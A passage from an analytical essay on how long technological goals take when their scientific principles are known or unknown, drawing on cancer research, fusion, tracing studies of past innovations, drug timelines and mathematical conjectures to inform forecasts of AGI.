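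Frank Rauscher, a virus expert at the National Cancer Institute, nevertheless thought it realistic to cut cancer deaths by a third by 1980 and by two thirds by 2000. The American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and took about three more decades to fall by a third. Most human cancers do not come from viruses. Knowledge of the enzyme, reverse transcriptase, proved very useful against AIDS instead. AZT, the first AIDS drug, works by blocking the enzyme, and Casadevall and Fang say the money spent on cancer made rapid progress against HIV possible.

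Sol Spiegelman's comparison with a moon landing attempted without Newton's laws has become the standard summary of what went wrong, but it is hard to establish when he first made it. Bunk connects the remark with the 1971 Act, not with the advertisement, but is a much later retelling. Rettig read the hearings and interviewed more than sixty people, but his index has no entry for Spiegelman. Quotations from this period are sometimes attached to the wrong event. Aberlin, in *Shooting for the Moon*, places Nixon's sentence about splitting the atom at the signing of the Act in December, although he had said it eleven months earlier. It is safest to describe the Newton remark as attributed to Spiegelman. In any case, he was hopeful about the science in February 1971. He had tested some 120 leukaemia patients for the new enzyme, and told Newsweek that the work was yielding "central information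 about the nature of the cancer cell".

The evidence for this objection doesn't depend on that quotation. Rettig describes how the associations of medical schools and experimental biologists organised against the bill. Benno Schmidt, the investor who chaired Yarborough's panel, later told Memorial Sloan Kettering that critics had said the campaigners would take money from other research and waste it on applied work because "we didn't have the fundamental knowledge to make our research productive". Schmidt had opposed these critics, so he had no reason to make them look far-sighted.

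Later discoveries support them. Eduardo Cazap was graduating from medical school in Argentina when Nixon signed the Act. He recalls in *Changing the paradigm in the cancer war* (2013) that doctors had only cell-killing drugs and a few hormones, and a limited understanding of the disease. AACR's *Landmarks in Cancer Research* dates the two-hit hypothesis, that a cancer can arise when a cell suffers two separate mutations, to 1971, the year of the Act. A researcher interviewed by Annenberg Learner says that cancer originates in genes, and that nobody had the tools to isolate particular human genes before about 1977. A planner in 1971 could not have scheduled work on these genes, because nobody could isolate them and most had not been named.

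When President Obama called for a "moonshot" to cure cancer in 2016, Casadevall and Fang made the same argument again in the journal *mBio*. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, said more bluntly that NASA had all the physics it needed, while cancer researchers "don't understand all of the basic science to be able to engineer a solution". Casadevall and Fang still supported the new programme. They expected it to produce useful discoveries even if it missed its target, as the war on cancer had done, and judged the risk low. Their critics worried that another broken promise would lose scientists the public's trust. Everyone involved agreed that principles were missing, so the dispute was more about how to advertise the research than whether to fund it.

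"Science-limited" describes a general cure for cancer well, but partly because the goal is so broad. Doctors told Newsweek that cancer was really a group of nearly 200 diseases. A single label hides how much progress has varied among them. *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* lists some successes since the Act, including imatinib, a drug for one kind of leukaemia, and a vaccine that prevents cervical cancer. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* points out that cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

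### Childhood leukaemia

Acute leukaemia in children fits the label worst. In 1948 Farber, working in Boston, reported that drugs blocking folic acid, a vitamin that dividing cells need, had put several children into remission. The cancer always came back. During the 1960s doctors at the National Cancer Institute and at St Jude hospital in Memphis began to give several drugs together and to continue treatment long after the patient seemed well.

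Acute leukaemia had once killed every child who had it within weeks or months. In 1971, Newsweek reported that nine in ten children now went into remission, half were alive and well after five years, and doctors had pronounced a few cured. A chart in the same article gives a five-year survival rate of only 2% for acute leukaemia. Newsweek did not explain the gap, but the chart probably includes adults and patients treated years earlier, while the better figures probably come from the leading hospitals. Later results confirmed the trend, and today about nine in ten children with the most common form survive.

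Doctors had some theory to guide them. They knew that most of the drugs killed dividing cells by interfering with DNA synthesis, and they reasoned that a cancer that became resistant to one drug would still be vulnerable to another. But nobody knew which genetic faults caused the disease or could have calculated which combination of drugs would cure it, so doctors found out by treating patients and counting how many survived.

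Much the same happened with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph nodes. William Gray, a Newsweek correspondent, described being treated for it in 1967, when doctors expected patients like him to live about two years. His doctors gave him four drugs at once, one derived from a war gas and another a variation on a rocket fuel. Almost three years after his last dose, he and nearly 40% of his fellow patients were still free of the disease, although about 35% had died.

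Curing childhood leukaemia was therefore never a science-limited goal. Like Smeaton's steam engine and the F-1 injector, it was a goal people could reach by trial and measurement. Someone who classified it as science-limited in 1960, because biologists understood so little, would have expected a cure to take far longer than it did.

Researchers using trial and error also couldn't tell in advance where it would stop working. Newsweek noted that doctors had no equally good drugs for solid tumours such as breast cancer, in which fewer cells are dividing at any moment. Farber had seen drugs begin to work against one deadly cancer within about 20 years and extrapolated from it to the others, which helps explain his confidence in 1969.

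### Fusion power

Fusion, the reverse of fission, releases energy by joining two light nuclei, and it powers the sun. Physicists at Cambridge first fused deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 1934, more than four years before anyone knew of fission. In 1946 G. P. Thomson, who had chaired the MAUD Committee, applied with a colleague for a patent on a fusion reactor. The physicists who started the fusion programmes had good reason to expect a repeat of the Manhattan Project's success.

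They soon had a formula as well. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot, which turns it into a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what such a plasma must achieve to produce useful energy. In the version that physicists now use for a mixture of deuterium and tritium (an even heavier form of hydrogen), the heat from fusion must at least replace the heat that leaks away:

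n × τ ≥ 12T / (⟨σv⟩ × E)

Here n is the number of particles per cubic metre, T is the temperature expressed as an energy, and τ is the confinement time, a measure of how long the plasma holds its heat. ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the part of each reaction's energy that stays in the plasma. At about 170 million degrees and 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, the confinement time has to be roughly two seconds.

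The Lawson criterion specifies only how good a plasma's confinement has to be for fusion. It looks like a governing principle, and people often cite it as proof that fusion has been an engineering problem since the 1950s, but builders also needed to predict which machine would achieve that confinement. This required knowing how fast heat leaks out of a particular plasma in a particular magnetic field, which nobody knew in 1955. Plasmas kinked and touched the walls, and small-scale turbulence often made even those that kept their shape lose heat far faster than theory predicted. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably produced fusion by heating, but they withdrew the claim a few months later because the neutrons they had detected came from instabilities.

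From then on, fusion researchers made progress mostly by trial and measurement. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine with a strong current flowing through the plasma. A British team confirmed the results the next year with its own laser equipment. Researchers have since fitted formulas to the results of many tokamaks and used them to estimate how well a larger one will confine heat. These formulas work reasonably well near the range of past machines, but physicists still do not fully understand the turbulence behind them.

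The National Ignition Facility in California takes another approach, using lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel. Its computer models predicted that it would reach ignition, the point where fusion heats the fuel enough to sustain a runaway burn, during a campaign that ended in 2012. The campaign fell well short because the real capsules mixed and distorted more than the models had predicted. On 5 December 2022, after a decade of changes to the capsules and laser pulses, a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In April 2025 the facility reached 8.6 megajoules. The 2022 shot showed that ignition was possible in a laboratory, but it did not produce a power source, because the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid.

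Researchers disagree about whether fusion now needs only engineering. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak near Boston, maintains that established tokamak physics and stronger magnets are enough for a machine that produces more energy than its plasma absorbs. The US Department of Energy's fusion roadmap of October 2025, though ambitious, lists gaps in materials, fuel supply and plasma confinement as well as in plant engineering. No one has yet exposed a reactor wall to years of fusion neutrons, or bred tritium inside a working reactor as fast as the reactor burns it. The plasma itself also still surprises physicists. In January 2026, a team at China's EAST tokamak reported stable plasmas above a density limit that had constrained tokamaks for decades.

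Most of the remaining gaps in fusion don't seem to need a new law of nature. They need measurements that require expensive new machines, so each round of trial and error takes years, whereas the F-1 team could run hundreds of tests in a single year. Fusion is therefore a bad example of a science-limited goal, although people use it as one. It better illustrates how slow trials delay a goal that depends on trial and measurement.

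### Where the clock starts

The bomb took six years and seven months from the discovery of fission, which makes engineering-limited goals look fast. The table gives two times for each case, one from the first serious proposal and one from the discovery of the principle. For goals still unmet, both times run to 2026.

| Goal | First serious proposal | Discovery of the principle | Reached | Years from proposal | Years from principle |
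|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1934, Szilárd's patent | 1938, fission | 1945 | 11 | 7 |
| Moon landing | 1919, Robert Goddard's paper on a rocket to the moon | 1687, Newton's laws; 1903, Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation | 1969 | 50 | 282 or 66 |
| General cure for cancer | 1928, Senator Neely's appeal for federal money to fight it | Not yet | Not yet | 98 so far | Not started |
| Cure for childhood leukaemia | 1948, Farber's drug trial | After the first cures | About 1971, for roughly half the children at leading hospitals | 23 | None needed |
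| Fusion power | 1946, Thomson's patent | 1934, the reaction; 1955, Lawson's criterion | Not yet | 80 so far | 92 or 71 so far |

The bomb took 11 years counting from Szilárd's 1934 patent, and more than four of those years passed before anyone knew of fission. The count may need to start even earlier. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience of British army engineers that whoever learned to release the energy in atoms would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. The bomb came 41 years after that lecture, and about five sixths of that time passed before fission was discovered. The bomb was a science-limited goal until then, and even Szilárd had been ready to give up on his patent.

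Timing the bomb from 1938 and cancer from 1971 counts the search for a principle in cancer's total but not in the bomb's. Timing both from the first serious proposal is fairer. The bomb's wait then grows from 7 years to 11 and cancer's from 55 to 98, so the ratio rises from about eight to one to about nine to one. Timing the bomb from Soddy's lecture instead lowers the ratio to about 2.4 to one. With only one case on each side, any of these ratios could be mostly luck.

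Timing goals from the discovery of their principle causes a different problem. The moon landing came 66 years after the rocket equation, close to the 71 years that have passed since Lawson's criterion for fusion. But for most of those 66 years, nobody was seriously trying to reach the moon. Once a government committed to it, the landing took eight years, and the bomb took less than three from the founding of the Manhattan Project in August 1942. Governments have funded fusion research for about 75 years. The known principle seems to have predicted how quickly people could finish once they seriously tried, but it was little help in predicting when they would start.

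Researchers can agree on when AGI became a goal. In 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed to study how machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, so the goal is 71 years old. Researchers disagree about whether anyone has discovered the principle needed to achieve it. A forecaster who counts from the first large language models, as if they were AI's equivalent of fission, is assuming that someone has.

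## Tracing studies: how much new science did past innovations need?

Four famous cases can't show how often successful projects had to wait for new science. In the 1960s and 1970s, three groups of American researchers looked at larger samples. Each group started with finished innovations and traced the new knowledge behind them back to the people who produced it. The first two results look contradictory. One group credited undirected science (research that scientists choose for themselves, not to solve a sponsor's problem) with 0.3% of the contributions it found, while the other credited it with about 70%.

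### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department and its services spent about $10 billion on research between 1945 and 1963, and officials wanted to know what the money had bought. According to *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), by the department's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of scientists and engineers, mostly from military laboratories, studied 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment. These included the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Where possible, the teams compared each one with an older system that did roughly the same job and looked for ideas the older system lacked. They traced each idea to its originator by asking the engineers who had used it where they got it, then asking that source the same question, and so on.

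They called each contribution an event, meaning a new idea and the work of testing it until it was first shown to be feasible. Most events were small, and the typical one cost around $50,000. A new howitzer needed only five to seven of them, including stronger steel, to become light enough for a helicopter to carry and to fire about 40% farther than the old one. Minuteman II needed about 50 that were not in Minuteman I. The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a longer search would have found.

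They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all the science was directed, meaning researchers did it in response to a problem someone had already identified, usually a military one. Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw the project, put undirected science at 0.3% of events. The Defense Department had paid directly for 85% of the events, and defence companies for another 9%.

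The teams generally searched back only to about 1945 for technology, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. If the older system already contained a cruder version of an idea, they went back only to when engineers developed that system. The sample included two nuclear warheads, but the discovery of fission could not appear among the events, because older warheads had used it too and the team examined only the non-nuclear parts. Raymond Isenson, the army officer who directed the project and wrote its final report, expected a study of the first atomic bomb to look different, with a few very important events accounting for most of the result.

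Isenson also found that fewer than 16% of the technology events rested on science done after 1935. The others applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and measurement, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. He found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way to do something: the transistor and related devices, and the thermal battery. More often, scientists explained a process that engineers were already using, which helped the engineers improve it.

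### TRACES and the starting date

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, was uneasy about the Hindsight findings even before their release. It paid for a study of its own, which the IIT Research Institute in Chicago carried out. The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, ceramics used in early computer memories
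- the video tape recorder
- the contraceptive pill
- the electron microscope
- matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them

The researchers drew a historical chart for each innovation and sorted its events into non-mission research (roughly Hindsight's undirected science), mission-oriented research, and development and application. Some of the events date from the 1850s. About 70% of all the events were non-mission research, which was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The researchers concluded that non-mission research had provided the origins of all five innovations.

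Much of the difference between the two results comes from how far back the searches went. Suppose a company finishes a small radar for fishing boats in 1965, to replace a bulky set from 1950. Its full history contains 20 events. Fourteen are undirected physics research from before 1935, beginning with James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism in the 1860s. One is a 1950s study, ordered by a radar manufacturer, of how choppy water scatters radio waves. The other five are improvements made after 1950, such as a lighter antenna and a more reliable transmitter.

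| Search rule | Undirected science | Directed science | Technology | Undirected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the 1850s, as in TRACES | 14 | 1 | 5 | 70% |
| Back to 1945, or 1935 for science, as in Hindsight | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0% |

Both rows cover the same radar and the same history. The first shows where the radar's principles came from, and the second shows what recent research added to it.

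Sherwin seems to have understood this. He wrote that the results "do not call in question the value of undirected science" over 50 years or more. He thought such science reaches engineers mainly in compressed form, through established theories, handbooks, textbooks and university courses. An engineer who uses Ohm's law to design a circuit does not think of Georg Ohm as a source, so a study that starts by asking engineers where they got their ideas will tend to miss his contribution.

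The two groups also drew the line between science and technology in different places. Hindsight's teams counted the development of a new material as technology, for example, while the TRACES researchers could count it as non-mission research if nobody had a specific application in mind. Searching further back doesn't necessarily raise the share credited to science. The radar's transmitter also depends on centuries of glass-blowing and metalworking, and if a historian added 30 events from those crafts, the undirected share would fall from 70% to 28%. Any such percentage depends on which earlier events the historian decides to count.

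The choice of innovations probably also mattered. Hindsight's teams mostly studied improved versions of existing weapons, whereas the electron microscope and the pill were new kinds of invention. An improved version can usually use principles already tested in its predecessor. So a forecaster who expects AGI to be an improved language model has more reason to rely on Hindsight than one who expects it to be a different kind of machine.

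### Comroe and Dripps

Hindsight also alarmed medical researchers. In 1966 President Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done, but "the time has come to zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps thought it was a mistake to apply lessons from weapons to medicine, so they traced medical advances instead. They reported to the National Heart and Lung Institute and published their results in *Science* in 1976. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes Comroe and Dripps's method in detail.

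Comroe and Dripps asked roughly 40 physicians to list the most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on them. The top ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With the help of 144 consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. Open-heart surgery, for instance, needed blood typing, drugs to stop clotting and a pump that could do the work of the heart and lungs. From thousands of papers, they chose 529 "key articles" that either changed the direction of later research or supplied a necessary fact, drug or technique. Articles of any age could qualify.

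They judged that 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented, meaning that their authors had shown no interest in any disease. They classed 62% as basic research, and people quote this figure more often. But they called research basic if the investigator was looking for the mechanism behind an effect, even if the purpose was to understand a disease. At least a fifth of the key articles must therefore have been both basic and clinically oriented, so the 41% is closer to the share of undirected science.

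Richard Smith, then an assistant editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called the study unscientific in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987). Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the physicians, how many replied or how they counted the votes. They did admit that many articles didn't fit neatly into one category, and that an analyst's expectations would influence the sorting.

Grant and colleagues took up Smith's challenge and tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. The method failed because they found no consistent way to decide which knowledge was essential. One of the advances they examined was giving steroids to women at risk of premature labour, which helps the baby's lungs to mature. Some doctors had known about it for years, but it became common only after researchers combined the results of several trials. The statistical method for combining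 trials was therefore essential too, and a search that includes statistics can go on almost indefinitely.

They then tried a more mechanical method, collecting papers from 1995–99 on five advances, taking the 5% of references those papers cited most often, and repeating the process until they had four generations of papers. This time only 2% to 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance. Grant and colleagues warn against making too much of these figures. The starting date may be part of the problem again, because their chain of citations covered only about 17 years, while non-mission research in TRACES was most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation. Doctors also rarely cite discoveries they learned about from textbooks.

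### How much was known when the projects began

None of these percentages shows directly whether a goal was science-limited. If a project needs 100 pieces of new knowledge and 99 of them are routine, it still can't succeed until someone supplies the last one. Critics of Hindsight made a similar point about the transistor, which the study counted the same as any minor improvement. Isenson defended equal weights by arguing that a transistor would have been of little use in a missile's computer if the other components had stayed large and unreliable. He was right that the missile needed all of them, but they may not have been equally hard to obtain. Engineers who need a smaller capacitor can set about making one, but Isenson himself argued that people who knew no quantum theory would hardly have invented the transistor. If AGI needs hundreds of engineering improvements and one discovery, a future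 tracing study could class over 99% of its events as technology, even if people had spent most of the time waiting for the discovery.

The age of the science is more informative, and Hindsight and TRACES largely agree on it. Most of the scientific principles behind these innovations were decades old when the innovations appeared. So builders usually had the science they needed when the projects began, but not everything else. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* (1967) that only 10% of the innovations in the newer weapons had existed when engineers designed the weapons' predecessors, 10 to 20 years earlier. A planner then could have relied on the physics but could not have listed most of the inventions.

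Even the people who started these projects underestimated how much knowledge was missing. Before work began on the Lance missile, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft, officials received assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events show that it did not. For Lance, 41% of the events came after development had started, as did 60% for Minuteman II. Isenson explains that engineers judge a new design by extrapolating from their experience, sometimes too far. The gaps were mostly in technology, and the engineers filled them, which gives some support to the distinction between science-limited and engineering-limited goals.

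### Projects that nobody traced

All three groups studied only successes. Isenson deliberately limited his study to research that people had used, and accepted that this could leave out something important. Comroe and Dripps excluded any paper that had not yet helped to produce one of their ten advances, so their study left out promising research that led nowhere, however much work it had taken.

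This makes it impossible to work out a success rate. If 90 out of 100 finished innovations relied on science that people already knew when they started, those 90 might have come from 100 attempts or from 10,000, and a tracing study would give the same result either way. It also can't show how many people tried to reach a goal without the necessary science, because most of them would have produced nothing to trace. A sample like Comroe and Dripps's couldn't include a general cure for cancer, because none existed. A fair comparison would have to start with a list of goals and follow them all forwards, including the abandoned ones.

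Hindsight includes one abandoned goal, but only because successful projects used its results. The Air Force's Navaho was a long-range missile that needed much better guidance and engines than anyone had when the programme began. The Air Force cancelled it in 1957, before it entered service. Isenson praises the programme for producing knowledge that engineers used in many later weapons, and he includes its contributions among his events.

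## Timing studies: how long goals of each kind have taken

Researchers who traced innovations backwards counted contributions, so they learned little about how long people had waited for the crucial ones. Other researchers, most of whom study medicine, have measured these waits. In medicine, papers, patents and drug approvals all have dates.

### Drugs and the research behind them

Fred Ledley and Laura McNamee, of Bentley University in Massachusetts, suspected that new drugs rarely succeed until scientists know enough of the underlying biology. To test this they needed a date at which a field became ready, and they estimated one from the number of papers about it. For each drug they searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for papers on the drug's target, the molecule in the body that it acts on. They then fitted a curve to the running total:

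log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the number at which the total would level off, r sets how steeply the curve rises, and t₀ is its midpoint. The logarithm of N follows an S-shaped curve, and the number of papers grows roughly exponentially during the steep middle stretch. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, call the start of that stretch the initiation point and its end the established point. The initiation point is where the curve bends upward most sharply, at t₀ − 1.32/r, and the established point is where it bends downward most sharply, at t₀ + 1.32/r.

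The established point marks the end of exponential growth in the papers on a target, but most of the papers may not have been written yet. Suppose the papers on a target will eventually total 10,000, with an initiation point in 1974 and an established point in 1999. The formula then gives about 7 papers by 1974, 100 by the midpoint and 1,400 by 1999, so six in seven are still to come. McNamee and colleagues suggest that papers multiply while new questions keep emerging, and that growth slows as researchers answer more of them.

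Their sample was the 138 new drugs that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved between 2010 and 2014. The curve fitted the targets of 102 of them. The median time from the initiation point was 25 years to the established point, about 28 to the first trials in people, and 36 to approval. The FDA approved none of the 102 before its target was established. Sofosbuvir, which cures hepatitis C, was quicker than most. The initiation point for its target was 1986, when researchers had just purified the virus but not yet cloned its genes, and the FDA approved the drug in 2013.

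Clinical trials and approval took a median of 8 years, with a range of 4 to 20. A company can plan this part of the process, though not its result. The wait before the first trial was three to four times as long.

The finding that no drug was approved before its target reached the established point is weaker than it looks. For 91 of the 102 drugs, the initiation point came before 1985, and targets typically took 25 years to become established. Most targets would have passed that point by the time of approval even if maturity made no difference. A proper test would also need targets for which companies tried and failed to make a drug. McNamee and colleagues had no failed drugs in their sample and don't claim to have shown causation.

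They also found that drugs spent an average of 8.5 years in trials if the trials began after the established point, and 11.5 years if they began before it. Some of this gap could come from how they chose the sample. All the drugs won approval within the same five years, so a drug with long trials must have started them early, when its target was less likely to be established.

Cancer drugs provide a better test because researchers found them in two different ways. McNamee and Ledley (2017), in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, studied 138 of them (a different set from the earlier 138). Researchers found 73 by starting from knowledge of a particular molecule. These were targeted drugs, which act on a chosen molecule, and biologics, such as antibodies and copies of natural proteins. The other 65 were phenotypic drugs, which researchers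 find by testing substances for a useful biological effect, often without knowing how they work. This time McNamee and Ledley fitted the curve to broad areas of research rather than single targets. One such area was monoclonal antibodies.

| | Targeted and biologic drugs | Phenotypic drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs | 73 | 65 |
| Approved before the established point | 14% | 68% |
| Average time from initiation to approval | 44 years | 34 years |
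| Average date of approval | 14 years after the established point | 2 years before it |

The distinction between kinds of goal roughly predicts this. Researchers can't design a targeted drug until someone has discovered its target, but they can find a phenotypic drug by trial and measurement. The phenotypic group includes many antimetabolites, the family that Farber's leukaemia drugs belonged to.

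The contrast does not appear among drugs approved between 2010 and 2014. All 15 phenotypic drugs with a fitted curve came after the established point, as did every other drug in that sample. But McNamee and colleagues could not identify a target from the literature for another 17 phenotypic drugs. So about one in eight new drugs in those five years reached patients without agreement on which molecule they act on.

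McNamee and Ledley admit that cause and effect could run the other way, if scientists publish less about a field once its drugs are close to approval. They think this can't be the whole explanation, because approvals of phenotypic drugs aren't linked to a slowdown in papers.

An earlier study of gene therapy may be their strongest evidence, because it includes failures. Before 2012, investors put more than $5 billion into gene therapy companies. Most of that money went into technologies that had not reached the midpoint of their growth curve, and none of the investments led to a product.

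The established point is still hard to use in forecasting, because McNamee and Ledley's method identifies it only after a field has matured. They say that the method cannot predict when exponential growth will slow. For example, it could not give an established point for synthetic biology, because growth in the number of papers in that field had not yet slowed.

### From a promising finding to a treatment

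In 2008 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, John Ioannidis and two colleagues published a study in *Science* of how long medical discoveries take to reach wide recognition. They found 32 treatments that were claimed to be effective in papers published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times, then looked up when each treatment was first isolated, made or patented. The median delay was 24 years, and the middle half ran from 14 to 44 years, according to Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*.

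The 24-year figure combines two groups of treatments. The median delay was 44 years for treatments whose claimed benefits were wholly or partly refuted by later research, and about 17 years for the rest. Many of the refuted claims concerned old substances such as vitamin E, which had been available for decades before anyone announced large benefits from it. Nobody was waiting for a discovery during those decades, and the claimed benefit turned out not to exist. The 17-year figure is therefore a better estimate of how long a working treatment takes, although the delays in that group ranged from 4 to 50 years.

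The citation threshold also shaped the sample by favouring treatments for common, high-profile diseases, as *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post on research ethics, points out. Bone marrow transplants and the antibodies used against cancer were not included.

The same *Science* paper cites a study that followed findings forwards in time, which the tracing studies did not do. Researchers took 101 findings with clear promise of clinical use, published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, and checked what had become of them by 2003. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those was in extensive use. The original study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, also reports that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to get one.

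These 101 findings show that timing only the successes is misleading. If every promising finding eventually became a treatment, with a median delay of 24 years, close to half of the 101 should have done so by 2003. Only about one in twenty did, so the typical promising finding led to no treatment within 20 years. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure the delay between different events, but that could hardly explain a tenfold gap.

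The choice of starting event matters for the drug studies too. McNamee and colleagues cite an analysis by Eder and colleagues that found a median of 22 years from the first papers identifying a drug's target or lead compound to approval. For the drugs that both groups studied, the initiation point comes about 12 years earlier than those papers, on average. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable, because their authors had measured different things between different points. So similar results of about 17 or 25 years in several studies are not good evidence that they have found the same delay.

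### Mathematical conjectures

A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Finding a proof requires no factory, clinical trial or government budget, and other mathematicians can usually check it within a few years, so almost all of the wait is for the idea. Trial and measurement don't shorten that wait much. For example, computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for trillions of numbers, but checking more numbers can't prove it.

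*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) describes the AI Impacts data behind Davidson's yearly chance of 1 in 170. The project collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. Leaving out the unsolved conjectures would have made the waits look too short, so the project used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that compares, at every age, the number of conjectures resolved at that age with the number still open. The share still open halves about every 117 years, which gives Davidson's figure.

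At a constant rate like this, the waits vary widely. Mathematicians would settle a quarter of conjectures within 49 years, but a quarter would still be open after 234 years.

A constant rate is surprising, because there are far more mathematicians now than there were in 1800. Perhaps their growing numbers are offset by the growing difficulty of the remaining conjectures, since mathematicians tend to solve the easier ones first. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, warn that the growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true distribution of proof times. They could not reject a constant rate of 1% a year in their own data, but they thought the data too few and the process too unsteady for a meaningful conclusion. Their rate implies an average wait of 100 years, compared with roughly 170 from the AI Impacts data.

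Both samples consist of conjectures that people remember. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the waits look too short. But conjectures can also become famous because they are hard, which would make the waits look too long.

Davidson considers these the best data he has for any of his four reference classes, but also the least relevant to AGI. A proof has to establish the exact statement, whereas an inventor can succeed with a partial solution, such as a drug that cures 60% of patients. Inventors can also reach the same goal by a different route, as the F-1's engineers did when they made the engine stable without a theory of stability. A technology that looks close also attracts money and people, which should raise its hazard rate, while even a famous conjecture may have only a handful of people working on it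 full-time.

The rate also comes from a period when human mathematicians worked without much help from AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying levels of autonomy, solved more than half of the First Proof problems, a set of questions from research mathematics. According to Scientific American, a language model has also produced valid proofs for at least two unsolved problems from Paul Erdős's list, with little human input. Many Erdős problems are obscure, so some may have stayed open because few people had tried them. Even so, the rate of 1 in 170 may no longer hold.

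### Projects whose builders knew the principles

People who start with a known principle can announce a completion date, but they usually miss it. The best-known records come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who has collected data on thousands of large projects. In *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (2014), Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the planned and actual schedules of 245 large dams. Eight in ten finished late, and the average dam took 44% longer than planned.

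In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) looked at 1,471 computing projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. But one project in six went over budget by an average of 200%, and over schedule by almost 70%. The software engineers had trouble with changing requirements, old systems and one another's code, and rarely needed new science.

These overruns are still small compared with the uncertainty about discoveries. A dam planned for six years would take between eight and nine with the average delay. The middle half of the waits for a proof would run from 49 to 234 years, a nearly fivefold range. Projects still run late when the principle is known, but knowing it seems to reduce the likely error from a factor of five or more to a factor of two or less.

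This comparison probably understates how long engineering goals take. Builders had finished many dams before these, so they had experience as well as theory. The builders of the first fusion power station will have much less experience to draw on. Overrun studies also measure time from a plan's approval, which leaves out the years a project spends waiting for money, and they usually cover only finished projects.

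### Lists of ambitious technologies

For a sample closer to AGI, Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to develop and eventually did. The median time to completion was 75 years. AGI has been a goal for 71 years, but this does not imply that it is nearly due.

The list can't support that conclusion because, like the tracing studies, it contains only successes. Taken at face value, it implies a better than even chance of success within a century. Davidson tries to correct for the missing failures by assuming only a 25% chance in his conservative estimate.

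Davidson did not separate the 11 cases by whether their governing principles were known at the start. With so few cases, that comparison could reveal only a very large difference. If five had known principles and six did not, all five would finish faster than all six by chance only once in 462 times. But if the groups overlapped much, a real difference could not be distinguished from chance. Even a complete separation would prove little unless whoever assigned the labels did not know the durations.

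Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment did not limit their list to successes. They chose ten important, ambitious technologies, including fusion reactors, quantum computing, lab-grown meat and RNA vaccines, and describe the selection in an *Overview* of their data. The choice of cases may still have biased the result, because they dropped an eleventh technology, reusable spaceflight, which people have clearly achieved. They dropped it because most of the work took place outside universities.

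Snodin and Kinniment dated when each field became self-sustaining, meaning that it was unlikely to disappear suddenly. Two of the ten fields never did: atomically precise manufacturing, which Drexler expected to produce assemblers, and a programme to reverse the damage of ageing. A field can also be self-sustaining and still be far from its goal. By their dating, fusion became self-sustaining in 1955, and it has still not reached its goal.

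RNA vaccines had to wait first for a scientific discovery and then for development. Snodin and Kinniment give a brief history in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, though they warn that they are not experts in these fields. Researchers began working on mRNA treatments in earnest in the early 1990s, but injected mRNA had deadly side effects in animals, and by the middle of the decade many thought the field had reached a dead end. Karikó and another scientist spent about ten years on the problem and in 2005 found a way to prevent the extreme inflammation. Companies then took another 15 years to bring a vaccine to the public, about as long as the search for the discovery had taken from the early 1990s. The final step, from the genetic sequence of the Covid virus to an authorised vaccine, took less than a year once governments were paying for speed.

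## Probability models of how long each kind takes

If a town still has neither its second bridge nor an earthquake signal after ten years, its residents should expect the bridge soon but become less hopeful about the signal. Simple probability models show how much the delay should change each forecast.

### A list of stages and a search

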